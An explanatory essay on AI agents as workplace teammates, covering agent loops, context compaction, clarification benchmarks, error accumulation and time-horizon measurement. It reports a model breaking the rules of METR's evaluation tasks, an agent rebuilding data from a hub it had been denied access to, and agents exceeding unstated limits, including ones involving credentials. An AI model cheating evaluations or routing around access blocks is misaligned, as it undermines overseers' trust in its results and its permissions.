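# AI agents as drop-in team members: taking assigned work and changing course mid-task

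## What a drop-in team member is and how an AI agent works

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by choosing one action after another, such as opening a file, running a search or sending a message. Several companies now offer agents as members of a team. These agents are meant to let a manager assign work in ordinary words, leave them alone for hours or days, and change the instructions partway through, much as she would with a colleague. A drop-in team member is an agent that can fill a role in an existing group in this way, without the group redesigning its work around it.

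Researchers and vendors also use "teammate" for systems that do much less. Knowing what each part of an agent does helps clarify what the stronger claim requires, and a small errand can show this.

### One errand through the loop

Suppose Priya, who runs an office, asks an agent to check the March travel claims against the receipts folder and email her a list of whatever is missing. The agent's model is a trained network that reads text and produces the next message or action. To open the folder, it needs the software around it, which engineers call the scaffold or harness. This software gives the model tools and memory and runs the loop in which the model acts. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and Priya's task would go through much the same steps.

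The scaffold first assembles a prompt, the full text that the model will read, with Priya's sentence at the end. In Codex, her sentence follows standing instructions, a list of the available tools with the format for calling each, a note on which folders the agent may write to, and a description of where on the computer it is working. Each message has a role that determines its priority. System messages rank highest, then the developer's, then the user's, then the model's own earlier messages.

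The model takes all this as input and produces either a message to Priya or a tool call, which is a short structured request for the scaffold to do something. Here, the first tool call is to list the files in the receipts folder. The scaffold runs the command, adds the result (say, 38 file names) to the end of the prompt, and calls the model again. The next tool call opens the claims spreadsheet, which has 41 rows. A few more open receipts with unhelpful names like "scan0017". Eventually the model produces a tool call to send an email listing three claims, receives the confirmation, and writes Priya a one-line reply with no tool call in it. That ends the turn, which covers all the work from her message to the reply and can include hundreds of tool calls.

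Codex sends the entire history with every call, and the model's only information about the errand is the text the scaffold gives it. When a setting such as the working folder or the agent's permissions changes partway through, Codex leaves the old entry in place where possible and adds a new one at the end. It does this because OpenAI's servers can reuse earlier computation only when the new prompt begins exactly as the last one did. With that reuse, the computation for a conversation grows in proportion to its length rather than to the square of its length. If Priya changes her mind, her old instruction also stays in the prompt, perhaps many pages above the new one, and the model has to work out which of the two still holds.

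The prompt cannot grow forever because every model has a context window, which limits how much text it can read and write in one call. Once a conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces the history with a shorter stand-in, a step called compaction. In early versions, the user typed a command and the model wrote a summary. Codex now compacts automatically, and the stand-in includes an encrypted item that users cannot read. Priya's receipts would never fill the window, but a job of several days might fill it many times. The model loses any detail dropped in compaction unless that detail is also in a file the agent can reopen.

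### The forecast of 2024

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, popularized the phrase "drop-in remote worker" in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that models like GPT-4, then the familiar benchmark for a strong model, already had the raw ability to do a fair part of many people's jobs, but that some fairly basic gaps kept them from using it.

One gap was onboarding. He compared GPT-4 to a smart new hire who arrived five minutes ago and has read none of the company's documents or chat history, and he thought that models with very long context windows could catch up by reading them. Another gap was endurance. Assuming that people think at about 100 tokens (word fragments) a minute, he estimated that GPT-4 could think coherently for the equivalent of a few minutes, while a model that could use millions of tokens could do the equivalent of months of work. The last gap was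 computer use. He thought a model should be able to join video calls, send email, read shared documents and use ordinary applications.

Once these gaps were closed, he expected an agent to join a company, go through onboarding like a human hire, message colleagues on Slack (a workplace chat program), use the company's software, and take on big projects that would take a person weeks. He predicted this for 2027, and thought such systems could then automate basically all jobs people can do remotely. He wrote that the error bars were large, and that progress might stop at expert chatbots.

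Aschenbrenner thought the drop-in worker would be far easier for firms to integrate than the models before it. Those earlier models would need a lot of tedious work, which he called "schlep", because firms would have to change their workflows and build infrastructure around them. He does not explain why the drop-in worker would be easier, but the reason follows from his list, since an agent that reads the same documents and uses the same applications as a person needs no special channel for its work. He also thought it plausible that the drop-in worker would arrive before firms had finished integrating the earlier models, so the economic gains would come in a jump.

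Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon suggested an earlier date. In January 2025 he wrote that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year, a line that Every's *What Happens When AI Joins the Org Chart?* (2025) immediately cited. A product fairly close to this forecast came out in June 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) describes a single instance of Claude, the company's model, shared by a whole Slack channel. Anyone in the channel can give it a task, and it can work on a project for hours or days, using the conversation as background. Anthropic said its internal version produced 65% of its product team's code.

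The agent still needs some setup before it can join a team, though. Administrators first decide which tools and data it may use in which channels, and set a spending limit. *I Think AGI Just Happened*, an enthusiastic commentary by Miessler, lists what a company connects at installation: code repositories, documents, the data warehouse, monitoring and ticketing. A human recruit needs accounts and permissions too, but the agent also needs separate identities for sales and engineering, each with its own memory. The forecast looks about half right here, since setting up the agent takes much less work than rebuilding a workflow but somewhat more than introducing a new colleague and giving them a laptop.

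In Aschenbrenner's 2024 description, the worker receives a project, works on it alone, and returns it finished. He does not discuss what happens if the project changes in the meantime.

### Tool, assistant, contractor, teammate

A tool does what its user makes it do and then stops. A system can use language fluently and still be a tool. *Out of sync* (2026), a five-week study of an AI teammate, distinguishes teammates from tools by whether they take initiative and persist. The study's software monitored each group's conversation and chose when the agent should speak, such as when a member had fallen silent. The agent returned to the same groups week after week.

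An assistant offers a recommendation and leaves the decision to a person. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) sorted 54 experiments from 53 papers on "human-AI teams" by who depends on whom, who leads, whether members could swap roles and how information travels. The most common arrangement, found in 18 of the experiments, was one AI advising one human who had the final say. In a typical case, a model proposes the breed of a dog in a photograph before the person answers. The person could have done the whole job alone, and Hughes and Habli find it hard to explain how an AI in this position is more than a tool.

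*Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) gives a higher figure, citing the review as showing that nearly half of this literature concerns an assistant that waits for the user to start. The review does contain a figure near half, 46%, but it is the share of experiments that would no longer qualify as teams if the AI had to have abilities of its own and people had to perceive it as a teammate. That group includes the 18 assistants plus seven experiments in which a human and an AI do the same job side by side, mostly in video games and puzzles.

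Fourteen of the review's experiments fall into its two main types of group with three or more members, and in 12 of those the group would come together for one task and then disband. So results about "human-AI teams" mostly do not concern an agent that stays with a working group. *Same Team Label, Different Evidence* (2026), an audit of the same field, similarly criticizes the use of "team" to mean one person taking AI advice, a classroom, a clinical workflow or delegation at work.

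The IRS, the US tax authority, gives the general rule in *Independent contractor defined* that a client may control only the result of a contractor's work, whereas an employer may also control what the worker does and how. An employee whose boss leaves her entirely alone is still an employee, because the boss has the right to step in. By this test, some current advice on managing agents is advice for hiring contractors. Miessler quotes Anthropic telling customers to brief Claude Tag "like a capable new hire", but the rest of the advice is to set the goal, leave the process to the agent and check what comes back.

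Working as a team includes stepping in on each other's work. *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2004) lists what people need in order to act jointly: an agreement to work together, predictability, common ground, and the capacity to direct one another, meaning that members can assess and modify each other's actions as conditions and priorities change. *How to make automated systems team players* (Christoffersen and Woods, 2002) had already paired this capacity with observability, since users can redirect a machine only if they can see what it is doing and what it will do next. Without observability, for example, an autopilot can silently compensate for ice on a wing until it nears its limits, and the crew then takes over late and unprepared.

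### Four conditions

Aschenbrenner's forecast and this older work on joint activity together divide the claim that an agent is a drop-in team member into four smaller claims.

The agent receives a task in the same form a person would. Priya did not define a receipt or explain what to do with an unreadable scan, and she would not have for a colleague either.

It finishes long work, over hours or days, without someone restarting it or piecing the results together.

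The agent accepts changes mid-task. Suppose Priya writes, twenty minutes in, that claims under £20 need no receipt and that she now wants April done as well, before March. The matches the agent has already made for March are still good, but its list of missing receipts may now be wrong. If the email has gone out, Priya needs a correction. She still wants March, but after April. The agent has to keep track of the active requirements, meaning everything she has asked for and not withdrawn, and discard whatever the new message has made false.

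A drop-in team member also fits in with the group's habits, such as whom to ask, where to post, and what can wait until Monday. People can be sensitive about these habits. In a post quoted on Simon Willison's blog (2026), OpenAI president Greg Brockman wrote that many people at OpenAI connect their ChatGPT to Slack, and that colleagues really dislike it when someone's ChatGPT asks them for help, even with work they would happily do if the person asked.

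An agent can satisfy one of these and fail another. Working for a long time under fixed instructions doesn't show that an agent will stay steady when the instructions change, and an agent that has spent six hours on a plan has more to revise than one that has spent six minutes.

### Three cases

The first example is an agent that works from a structured ticket queue. Each ticket has set fields and a test for completion, and the agent closes one before opening the next. Some of the work that OpenAI's engineers give Codex is similarly well scoped. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* mentions refactoring, renaming, writing tests and sorting on-call issues. If the group built the queue for the agent, the agent doesn't receive tasks as a person would, because whoever fills in the ticket has already interpreted the request. The agent may complete long tasks if the tickets are large. Changes mostly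 arrive as new tickets, so it seldom has to revise work midway, and it follows the queue instead of the group's usual habits. This automation is useful, but the group has redesigned the work around the agent.

Whether an agent counts as a drop-in team member depends partly on the team it joins. Many help desk workers already spend all day on tickets from a queue, and an agent that takes the same tickets, unaltered, receives its tasks as a person would.

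An agent that delivers a self-contained freelance project does better. The client writes a brief for a human stranger, and the agent works from it and returns a finished product. The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance jobs, tests this arrangement. An agent that succeeds shows that it can take a task as given, though a brief for a stranger leaves less unsaid than a request to a colleague, and that it can finish long work if the project is long. It does not show that it can accept changes, because the brief stays fixed until delivery, or that it can fit into a group, because there is none. Such an agent is a drop-in contractor, which may be what a company wants for many purposes.

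The agent that shares a channel with nine colleagues is the only one of the three that needs all four abilities, but being in the channel does not show that it has any of them. An agent that handles each request without regard to the last is still an assistant, even if it serves more people. According to Anthropic, Claude Tag takes requests in plain language, carries work over days, and has a memory of the channel that gives it some knowledge of the group's habits. Anthropic's announcement does not cover what Claude Tag does when a second colleague contradicts the first mid-task.

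That will happen often. One person whom Qadri and colleagues interviewed compared the team's agent to an intern with nine people giving it orders. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) recommends that in a shared tool, one person's latest request should not silently override what the team has agreed, even though an agent that obeys the latest message would be simple to build. If a colleague of Priya's tells the agent to forget about April, the agent needs to determine whether that colleague gets to decide, and if it cannot tell, it should ask both Priya and the colleague.

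## Taking an assignment that leaves things unsaid

Priya's one-sentence request to check the March travel claims leaves out most of what a newcomer would need to know, though a colleague who has been in the office for a year would already know most of it. She doesn't say what the list is for, and an auditor would want more detail than someone who only plans to chase people for receipts. She sets no limits, so the agent can't tell whether it may write to the claimants itself. She gives no deadline and doesn't mention that the finance director must approve any payment without a receipt.

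An agent that meets such a gap can look the answer up, ask someone, or assume something and carry on, and a single task may call for all three. Suppose one claim comes with a hotel's booking confirmation instead of a receipt. The company's expense policy covers this, so the agent should check the policy instead of asking Priya. Another claim belongs to a director whose receipts are in a folder marked confidential, which the agent happens to have access to. The agent can't look up whether Priya wants it in that folder, and it can't undo reading the files, so it should ask her first. Priya also hasn't said how to sort the list. The agent should choose alphabetical order, since she can re-sort the list in seconds.

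Gaps like these are common in real work. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, studied 100 conversations between software developers and coding agents. In 56% of them, the first instruction left out something the job turned out to need. Users later added useful requirements, and the agent could have inferred 52% of these from the project itself. In one example, a user whose checkout page keeps timing out asks for a module that retries the payment. The logs show that most of the timed-out payments went through and only the confirmation was lost, so an agent that follows the instruction exactly will charge customers twice. Asking the user wouldn't help much, because the user doesn't know that the payments went through.

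### What the scaffold has to supply

A new colleague gets an account, can read the team's past chat, keeps a note of what they agreed to do, and can ask a question and work on something else while waiting for the answer. An agent has these only if its scaffold provides them. Claude Tag has some version of each.

The agent's separate identities keep each department's data and memories apart. With permission, the agent can also learn from other channels, though Anthropic says that it does not report from private ones. In a direct message, it replies privately and uses the sender's own tools. These restrictions protect sensitive data, but they may also keep the agent from finding a fact that a request leaves out. Todorova (2026), in *How Anthropic employees use Claude Tag*, describes an employee who wanted a list of everyone who had asked for a certain feature. The agent was denied access to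 the company's product-feedback hub, so it pieced together the hub's entries from mentions of them in Slack and delivered about 24 accounts in 26 minutes. Todorova presents this as a success, but a stricter manager might have preferred that the agent ask first, since a block can be deliberate.

Earlier discussion is less useful to an agent when part of it is missing. Another employee pointed the agent at a thread of more than 15 messages, in which colleagues disagreed somewhat about what a sales representative needed, and told it to write the one-page document the representative was asking for. It produced a two-page draft in about two minutes. When she asked whether everything in the draft was correct, the agent separated the claims it had checked against public documentation from its own framing, which it marked for the product lead to approve. She then noticed that it had worked from a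 truncated copy of the thread, which had skewed the draft, and pasted in the rest. The document took four versions and 45 minutes, instead of the hours she would otherwise have spent on it.

The written record matters more as the work gets longer. Claude Tag can schedule tasks for itself, and when it starts one, the conversation that led to it may be far up the channel. Anthropic gives administrators a log of everything the agent has done and who requested each task, so they can find out whom to ask about a puzzling piece of work. Everyone in the channel can also see what the agent is working on and continue from where the last person stopped.

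The agent in Planner, Microsoft's task-board application, has a more formal way to ask questions and wait for answers. *Execute tasks with Planner agent* lists four states for a task: queued, in progress, needs input, and done. When the agent lacks information, it writes its questions into the task itself. The user answers them there and presses "Regenerate", and the task goes back into the queue or straight into progress. Even a finished task stays open until a person has reviewed it and marked it complete. Because the questions are kept in the task, they don't scroll out of sight as they can in a Slack thread. However, the task stalls until somebody notices the "needs input" label. Anthropic's announcement describes no such waiting state for Claude Tag, which talks to people in the thread.

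A team can also teach an agent when to ask. At Anthropic, Claude Tag checks marketing documents before the lawyers do. Todorova describes a review in which it flagged three items and, minutes later, settled one of them itself from internal documents. The lawyer in charge replied that Claude Tag could have verified all three, and had it add this to its standing instructions for future reviews.

It is unclear how much Anthropic relies on the agent, because reports describe the 65% figure differently. Anthropic used it for code that the agent created, but Quartz says the agent reviews and merges 65% of the product team's code changes, and attributes this to Cat Wu, a head of product at Anthropic. *Anthropic launches Claude Tag, a tool that works like a virtual employee* (Nolan, 2026) also cites Wu and says the agent approves and incorporates that share. The difference matters because a team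 that lets an agent approve changes gives up a check it would normally want on code an agent wrote. Neither article quotes Wu directly on this point, so they may well have changed the figure's meaning by paraphrasing it. Anthropic's own wording is the better guide, though "created" leaves open how much people had to correct.

### Whether agents notice a gap and ask about it

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) was an early test, using models from 2024 and 2025. It took 500 real bug reports that human annotators had judged complete and used a language model to cut each one down to a vague summary. An agent received either the full report or the summary and could ask a simulated user questions. Ideally, it would ask questions whenever it received a summary and never when it received a full report.

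The models almost never asked questions when the prompt didn't tell them to. When the prompt told them to ask if anything was unclear, Claude Sonnet 4 asked no questions about 44% of the summaries and asked unnecessary questions about 8% of the full reports. A stronger prompt, which described questions as critical to success, reduced these rates to 18% and 3%, the best result of the six models. Qwen 3 Coder, which was about as good at fixing bugs as Claude Sonnet 4, never asked under any prompt, while Llama 3.1 70B asked about nearly everything once the prompt encouraged it. The summaries were vaguer than most real incomplete reports, which tend to include error messages and bits of code, so an agent that overlooks the gaps in the summaries will probably overlook smaller ones too.

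Some gaps show up only once the work has begun. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) puts three to five gaps into each of 300 software and database tasks. One request, for instance, is to count "quick pit stops" in a database that has no definition of quick. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's questions uncovered 11% of the gaps when it had only the task text and 61% when it could explore the database. A manager who tells an agent to ask all its questions before starting will therefore miss most of the important ones.

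When Opus 4.6 was given all the missing information, it solved 90.7% of the database tasks within three attempts. When it had to decide for itself what to ask, it solved 39.3%, and on software tasks its rate fell from 69.1% to 9.4%. This measure is harsh because one unresolved gap was enough to fail a task, so Trinh and colleagues also scored the questions themselves. Precision, P, is the share of questions that address a real gap. Recall, R, is the share of gaps that the questions resolve. The score is 2PR/(P + R). An agent that resolves four gaps out of five by asking 50 questions scores only 14.5%, because 46 of the questions were unnecessary. Opus 4.6 scored 57.5% on the database tasks, and no model scored above 42% on the software tasks.

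Results from late 2026 are not much better. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users with different habits. On tasks that required finding information, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, while no other model got above 5%. Of the 609 questions the models asked in total, 24% concerned something the user had left out, and more than half were about things the user had already said. *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate phones, distinguishes details an agent could find in the user's history from those only the user knows. The best agent asked for 44.3% of the details only the user knew.

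A user can change how often agents ask a good deal. On tasks that called for action, the agents in *PersonaCUABench* asked 78% of the time when the user wanted to review things first and 16% of the time when the user had told them to go ahead.

A manager who looks only at success rates can miss how much agents guess. *EgoUseBench* (2026) gave four agents ambiguous requests to pick out an item on a website, with first-person images as context. Reviewers read the 78 runs that ended with the right item. In 69 of them, the agent chose while the request still had at least two possible readings. In only three of the 78, the agent received an answer that resolved the ambiguity before it chose.

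### How much an answer helps

Answers to an agent's questions clearly help it fix a single bug. In a separate experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues required the agents to ask questions, and the answers raised the share of bugs they fixed by up to 74% over working from the summary alone. With answers, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with full reports. It asked about four questions per bug, compared with six for Qwen 3 Coder, but learned almost as much because it read the code first and asked only about what it couldn't find there.

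Building a whole program from a vague request is harder. *ICAE-Bench* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) started from 480 real open-source projects in 12 programming languages. For each project, the researchers wrote a detailed requirements document, averaging about 6,800 tokens, then shortened it to a request of about 280. The agent could ask a simulated user up to 16 questions, and the user could answer only from stored records of the missing requirements. Tests of the program's behavior determined the score.

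Claude Opus 4.8 did best, passing 38.2% of the tests. GPT-5.5 came second with 37.2%, even though it recovered more of the hidden requirements (73.7% against 69.6%). Newer models have since replaced both. In follow-up experiments on 50 of the smaller projects, Peng and colleagues added every available answer to the vague request at the start, as a list of questions and answers. Four of the six models still did worse than with the original document, which presented the same requirements in a coherent form.

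Allowing more questions did not reliably help either. GLM-5.1 passed 22.9% of the tests with a limit of 8 questions, 37.4% with 16, and 34.4% with 24, even though it kept learning more about the requirements. Giving it example inputs and outputs as files it could run helped most, raising its score from 37.4% to 61.8%. It could have got the same examples by asking, so the gain came from being able to check its work against them right away. This suggests that a manager may help more by giving one worked example of the result she wants than by answering another round of questions.

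Later work supports this. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Just Ask*, tested six models on 341 software projects and found that a round of questions improved both the written requirements and the resulting code. But the models that asked the best questions did not always write the best requirements, and conversations with vague users were long and yielded little. In *PersonaCUABench*, when an agent asked about a requirement the user had left out, its finished work met that requirement in 10 of 33 cases on information tasks and 14 of 20 on action tasks. Some of the failures came from the simulated user, since 9% of its answers contradicted the task.

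### Looking things up, and unstated limits

Agents also miss much of what they could find out for themselves. Liu and colleagues built 64 software and research tasks, each with five requirements that an agent could discover from the project's code, its records or a trial run. The simulated user knew few of them. GPT-5.6-Sol met all five in 64.1% of tasks when given the full requirements, but in 10.9% at the first attempt when given only the user's partial instruction, even though it was prompted to treat the instruction as evidence of what the user needed. Success rates for all eight leading models tested fell by 53 to 67 percentage points without the full requirements. Writing a plan first did not raise the success rate of any of the three models tested with it.

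The agents often failed despite having the information they needed. In a review of 100 failed runs, the most common fault, at 25%, was that the agent made up a rule where the project had documented one. In another 21%, a trial run displayed the problem and the agent never fixed it. Feedback helped more. After each delivery, the simulated user reported what went wrong, such as a customer paying twice, and by the fourth attempt the best model met all the requirements in 62.5% of tasks. In real use, that feedback would come only after a customer had already paid twice.

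Unstated limits are the most worrying gap, because the work can look finished even when the agent has broken them. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in four scaffolds on 48 tasks, and removed or blurred the goal, the background information or the limits. With complete instructions, the agents finished the work within the limits in 76.5% of runs. Without a stated goal, this fell to 12.5%. When only the limits were missing, the agents finished 77.5% of the time, as often as before, but they kept within the limits in 4.7% of runs and never did both. Faulting an agent for breaking a rule that nobody told it is a little unfair, but some of the violations involved protected data such as login credentials, where a careful newcomer would have asked.

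The agents rarely asked questions. Huang and colleagues gave no replies, but they estimated how much replies would have helped by assuming that an agent that asked would then have done as well as with complete instructions. On this estimate, success would rise from 12.5% to 36.6% without a stated goal, but only from zero to 3.2% without stated limits. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) similarly found that, across models and scaffolds, agents with vague instructions for running computer systems acted on the wrong target or went beyond what the user meant.

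A different scaffold can get agents to ask more often without a better model. In *AM-Bench*, agents asked in 26.6% of the incomplete tasks with the NullClaw scaffold and in 8.5% to 10.7% with the other three. Training also helps. Trinh and colleagues trained a mid-sized model to ask better questions, and it solved more tasks as a result, including in a domain it had not trained on. *CLEAT* (2026), another training method, produced an agent that asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions and judged correctly whether to ask in 84% of all cases, though the test used only short written instructions. For now, Huang and colleagues advise users to state first what the agent may do and which data it may use. Priya would do well to add that the agent should write only to her.

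## Carrying work through over days

Suppose the March check goes well and Priya asks the agent to repeat it for the whole of last year. That is nearly 500 claims, with receipts in four offices' folders. The job takes three days and produces far more text than the model's context window can hold, so the scaffold has to carry information from one stretch of work to the next. Scaffolds do this in several ways, often in combination, and each can lose something Priya would care about.

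### Working past the context window

In compaction, the model has to choose what goes into the summary before anyone knows what will matter. Say the agent matches a hotel bill to one salesman's claim in February, and the summary later reads "February finished, four receipts missing". If the same bill turns up under a colleague's claim in June, the agent will probably accept it again, because the summary left out the details that could have exposed the duplicate.

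The loss is worse when the work consists of learning from failed attempts. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, gives debugging a complex system as a typical task of several hours. Each fix reveals new problems, which make sense only to someone who knows what they already tried. If a summary keeps the current plan but leaves out the failed attempts, the agent may well repeat them.

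An agent can also keep notes in a file as it works. The file survives compaction word for word, and Priya can read and correct it. But the notes help only if the agent writes them accurately and rereads them at the right moment. If it misreads one folder in January and notes that the Leeds office never keeps train receipts, it will apply that mistake to eleven more months. A note that includes its evidence ("Leeds, January folder only") is easier to question later.

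An agent can also hand parts of the job to sub-agents, which are separate runs with their own context windows that send back only a report. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* describes research agents that break a goal into steps and run several sub-agents in parallel. Priya's job divides well, since January's claims hardly depend on June's. The duplicate hotel bill is an exception, because no sub-agent sees both months. Each sub-agent also has only the information the lead agent gives it. If the lead agent leaves out the rule that claims under £20 need no receipt, all twelve sub-agents will search for receipts that aren't needed. They may also settle the same question differently, accepting a taxi app's email as a receipt in May but not in July.

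Finally, a scaffold can save the conversation, the files and the list of finished steps, so that the agent can resume after a crash or an overnight pause. The saved state doesn't include what happened elsewhere in the meantime. For example, if a claimant uploaded three receipts overnight, the agent's list is now wrong. And if the connection drops after the agent sends an email but before the scaffold records it, the restarted agent may send the email again unless the scaffold first checks whether it went out.

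### How small errors add up

An agent that loses nothing can still make mistakes, and longer work gives it more chances to make them. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, all *n* steps succeed with probability *p*ⁿ. At 95% per step, an agent would complete twenty steps without a mistake about 36% of the time. To do so 90% of the time, it would need a success rate of about 99.5% per step.

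Real work departs from this formula in two ways. An agent can go back and repair a mistake, and a mistake left in place can make later steps harder. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) measured both effects in software work. They divided the histories of 140 Python projects into 280 chains of 20 requests, and the requests in each chain together rebuild what the developers had built. For each request, the agent reads a written specification, changes the code, runs any tests it chooses and submits. Hidden tests based on the developers' own then check the code, but the agent isn't told the result. The next request starts a new conversation with the code as the last one left it, including any mistakes.

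Ten agents attempted every chain eight times. On average they completed 95% of requests taken one at a time, but only 51% of chains. A chain counts toward the 51% if the code passes every hidden test after request 20, even if the agent got an earlier request wrong and later repaired the fault. The 51% is therefore not comparable with the formula's 36%, which assumes independent errors and counts only chains with no mistakes. The comparable figure is 39%, the share of chains in which every request passed at its own step and nothing that worked ever stopped working.

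The formula does rather well here, since a success rate of about 95.4% per step would give 39%. But this doesn't show that the errors are independent, because the chance of a perfect run depends only on how often an agent makes a first mistake, and later mistakes don't affect it.

Those later mistakes do become more common. Agents fail the same request 9 to 19 percentage points more often when they start from code with an undetected fault than when they start from the developers' code. They rarely find the fault afterwards, and only 14% to 33% of the tests that fail at some point ever pass again.

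| Model | Chains with working final code | Chains with no miss or breakage at any step | Success on next request, no earlier failures outstanding | Success on next request, three or more outstanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7% | 55.8% | 96.5% | 78.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61.6% | 50.5% | 95.8% | 61.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.2% | 38.7% | 93.9% | 69.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 33.7% | 92.1% | 79.1% |
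| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.2% | 27.5% | 90.7% | 66.5% |

The last column exaggerates the harm somewhat, because failures are concentrated in chains with harder requests. All ten agents completed 16% of the chains on the first attempt, and all ten failed another 16%. This is far more agreement than chance would produce, so a second agent will often fail where the first one did.

The table also shows how much a small gain per step raises the share of perfect chains. That share doubled between Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in May 2026, and Opus 5.5, which it released in September. By the formula, the success rate per step had to rise only from about 94% to 97%.

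### What a check along the way is worth

When the earlier requests had all passed their tests, agents succeeded on the next one almost as often building on their own code as on the developers', with an average difference of about one point. Problems came instead from mistakes that nobody had caught. Agents submitted work once their own tests passed, but those tests barely lowered the chance that the work contained a mistake.

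Another agent could not reliably do the checking either. The ten models were right 53% of the time when asked whether a finished piece of code was correct. The Claude, GLM and Kimi models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code, while OpenAI's models rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code.

Someone who tries out an agent's work can help a good deal by reporting that it fails, even without knowing what is wrong. After each failed request, Cuadron and Gupta told the agent only that verification had failed and gave it one round to repair the work. This raised the share of completed chains from 51% to 59%. Repairing without details also did some damage, raising the share of chains in which something stopped working by 3 to 9 points. With the two models tested for this comparison, naming the failing tests once helped about as much as three rounds of saying only that verification had failed. Wrongly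 rejecting one correct submission in ten lowered completion by at most 2 points.

Priya should therefore open January's list before the agent starts on February, and tell it specifically that the Leeds train fares look wrong.

These agents began every request with no memory of the earlier ones and did not know that more would follow. An agent with good notes might do better, but its notes might also wrongly describe a broken feature as working. Changing the scaffold alone did not help, as four of the models completed no more chains in three other scaffolds than in the original.

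### Whole projects, with people as judges

Hidden tests can check software but not an advertisement or a bathroom design, so the Remote Labor Index relies on human judges. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for clients, including a model of an engagement ring and an animated advertisement for a tree surgeon. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the projects took freelancers a median of 11.5 hours and a mean of 28.9. Three reviewers compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as at least as good.

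At the launch in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, managed this on 2.5% of projects. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 (38 of 240 projects), 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gave Fable 5 a slightly higher 16.1%, when reviewers had judged only 218 of the 240 projects. Anthropic and OpenAI have released several models since, so 15.8% probably understates what the best agents could do by late 2026.

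Better models account for only part of the rise, because the test setup also changed. In the first tests, each agent had one hour. By the time Fable 5 was tested, an agent had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a budget of $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5 because it costs more to run. A second agent played a demanding client, opening the files and sending the work back until it was satisfied or the budget ran out.

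The Center for AI Safety found that this critic improved the work. That is consistent with the poor reviewers in BOBA-Bench, because a critic can point out enough faults to help even if it can't reliably tell good work from bad. When the Center for AI Safety also had an agent do the final judging, the agent put GPT-5.5's score at 17.9%, nearly three times what the human judges found. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its actual 3D model was a crude, misshapen block, which a judge could notice only by opening the model.

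The agents succeeded as often, or slightly more often, on projects that took freelancers longer. They could do some digital art and programming in minutes that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly. The earlier agents' failures did include some faults typical of long work. About 36% of the failed projects were incomplete, and about 15% had inconsistencies, such as a house design that changed from one view to the next.

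Agents score much higher on long professional tasks when a test can verify the outcome. Gemini 4 Carbon passes 45.9% of the 122 public tasks in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, and the next five models pass between 41% and 43.4%.

*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) argues that even a perfect score on the Remote Labor Index, or on the office-work benchmarks GDPval and APEX-Agents, would not show whether an agent can hold a job. In all three, the prompt is fixed, nobody answers questions or gives feedback, and the company's policies and strategy play no part. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index also supply exactly the information needed, whereas an employee has to find it among everything else. APEX-Agents does include irrelevant files and half-finished projects, though Brand and Burnham couldn't say how realistic they were.

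They expect that high scores would lead professionals to delegate and check more and do less of the work themselves, but would not replace them. The scores have risen a lot since they wrote this in February 2026, but their argument concerns the form of the tasks, which has not changed. The argument is weakest for freelancing, where a stranger with a brief does start with little context.

### What a time horizon measures

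METR's time horizons are the best-known measure of how long a task an agent can handle. METR has skilled people attempt each task and records how long they take, then runs agents on the same tasks. It fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *t* is the time a person needs and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the agent succeeds half the time, and *h* is its 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is shorter. With β at 1, for example, it would be a quarter of *h*.

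An eight-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person eight hours, if that person had the right skills but no background in the project, like a new hire. The agent may spend less time, since METR finds that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete. A thousand one-hour problems do not count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could share them out.

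Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that GPT-4's horizon was about four minutes in March 2023, and Claude Opus 4.6's was about 12 hours in February 2026. But the margin of error for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because it could solve some of the hardest tasks METR had. In May 2026, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Cheating makes measurement even harder. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol broke the rules of METR's tasks more often than any public model before it. Its time horizon was about 11.3 hours if the runs where it cheated counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considered neither figure robust.

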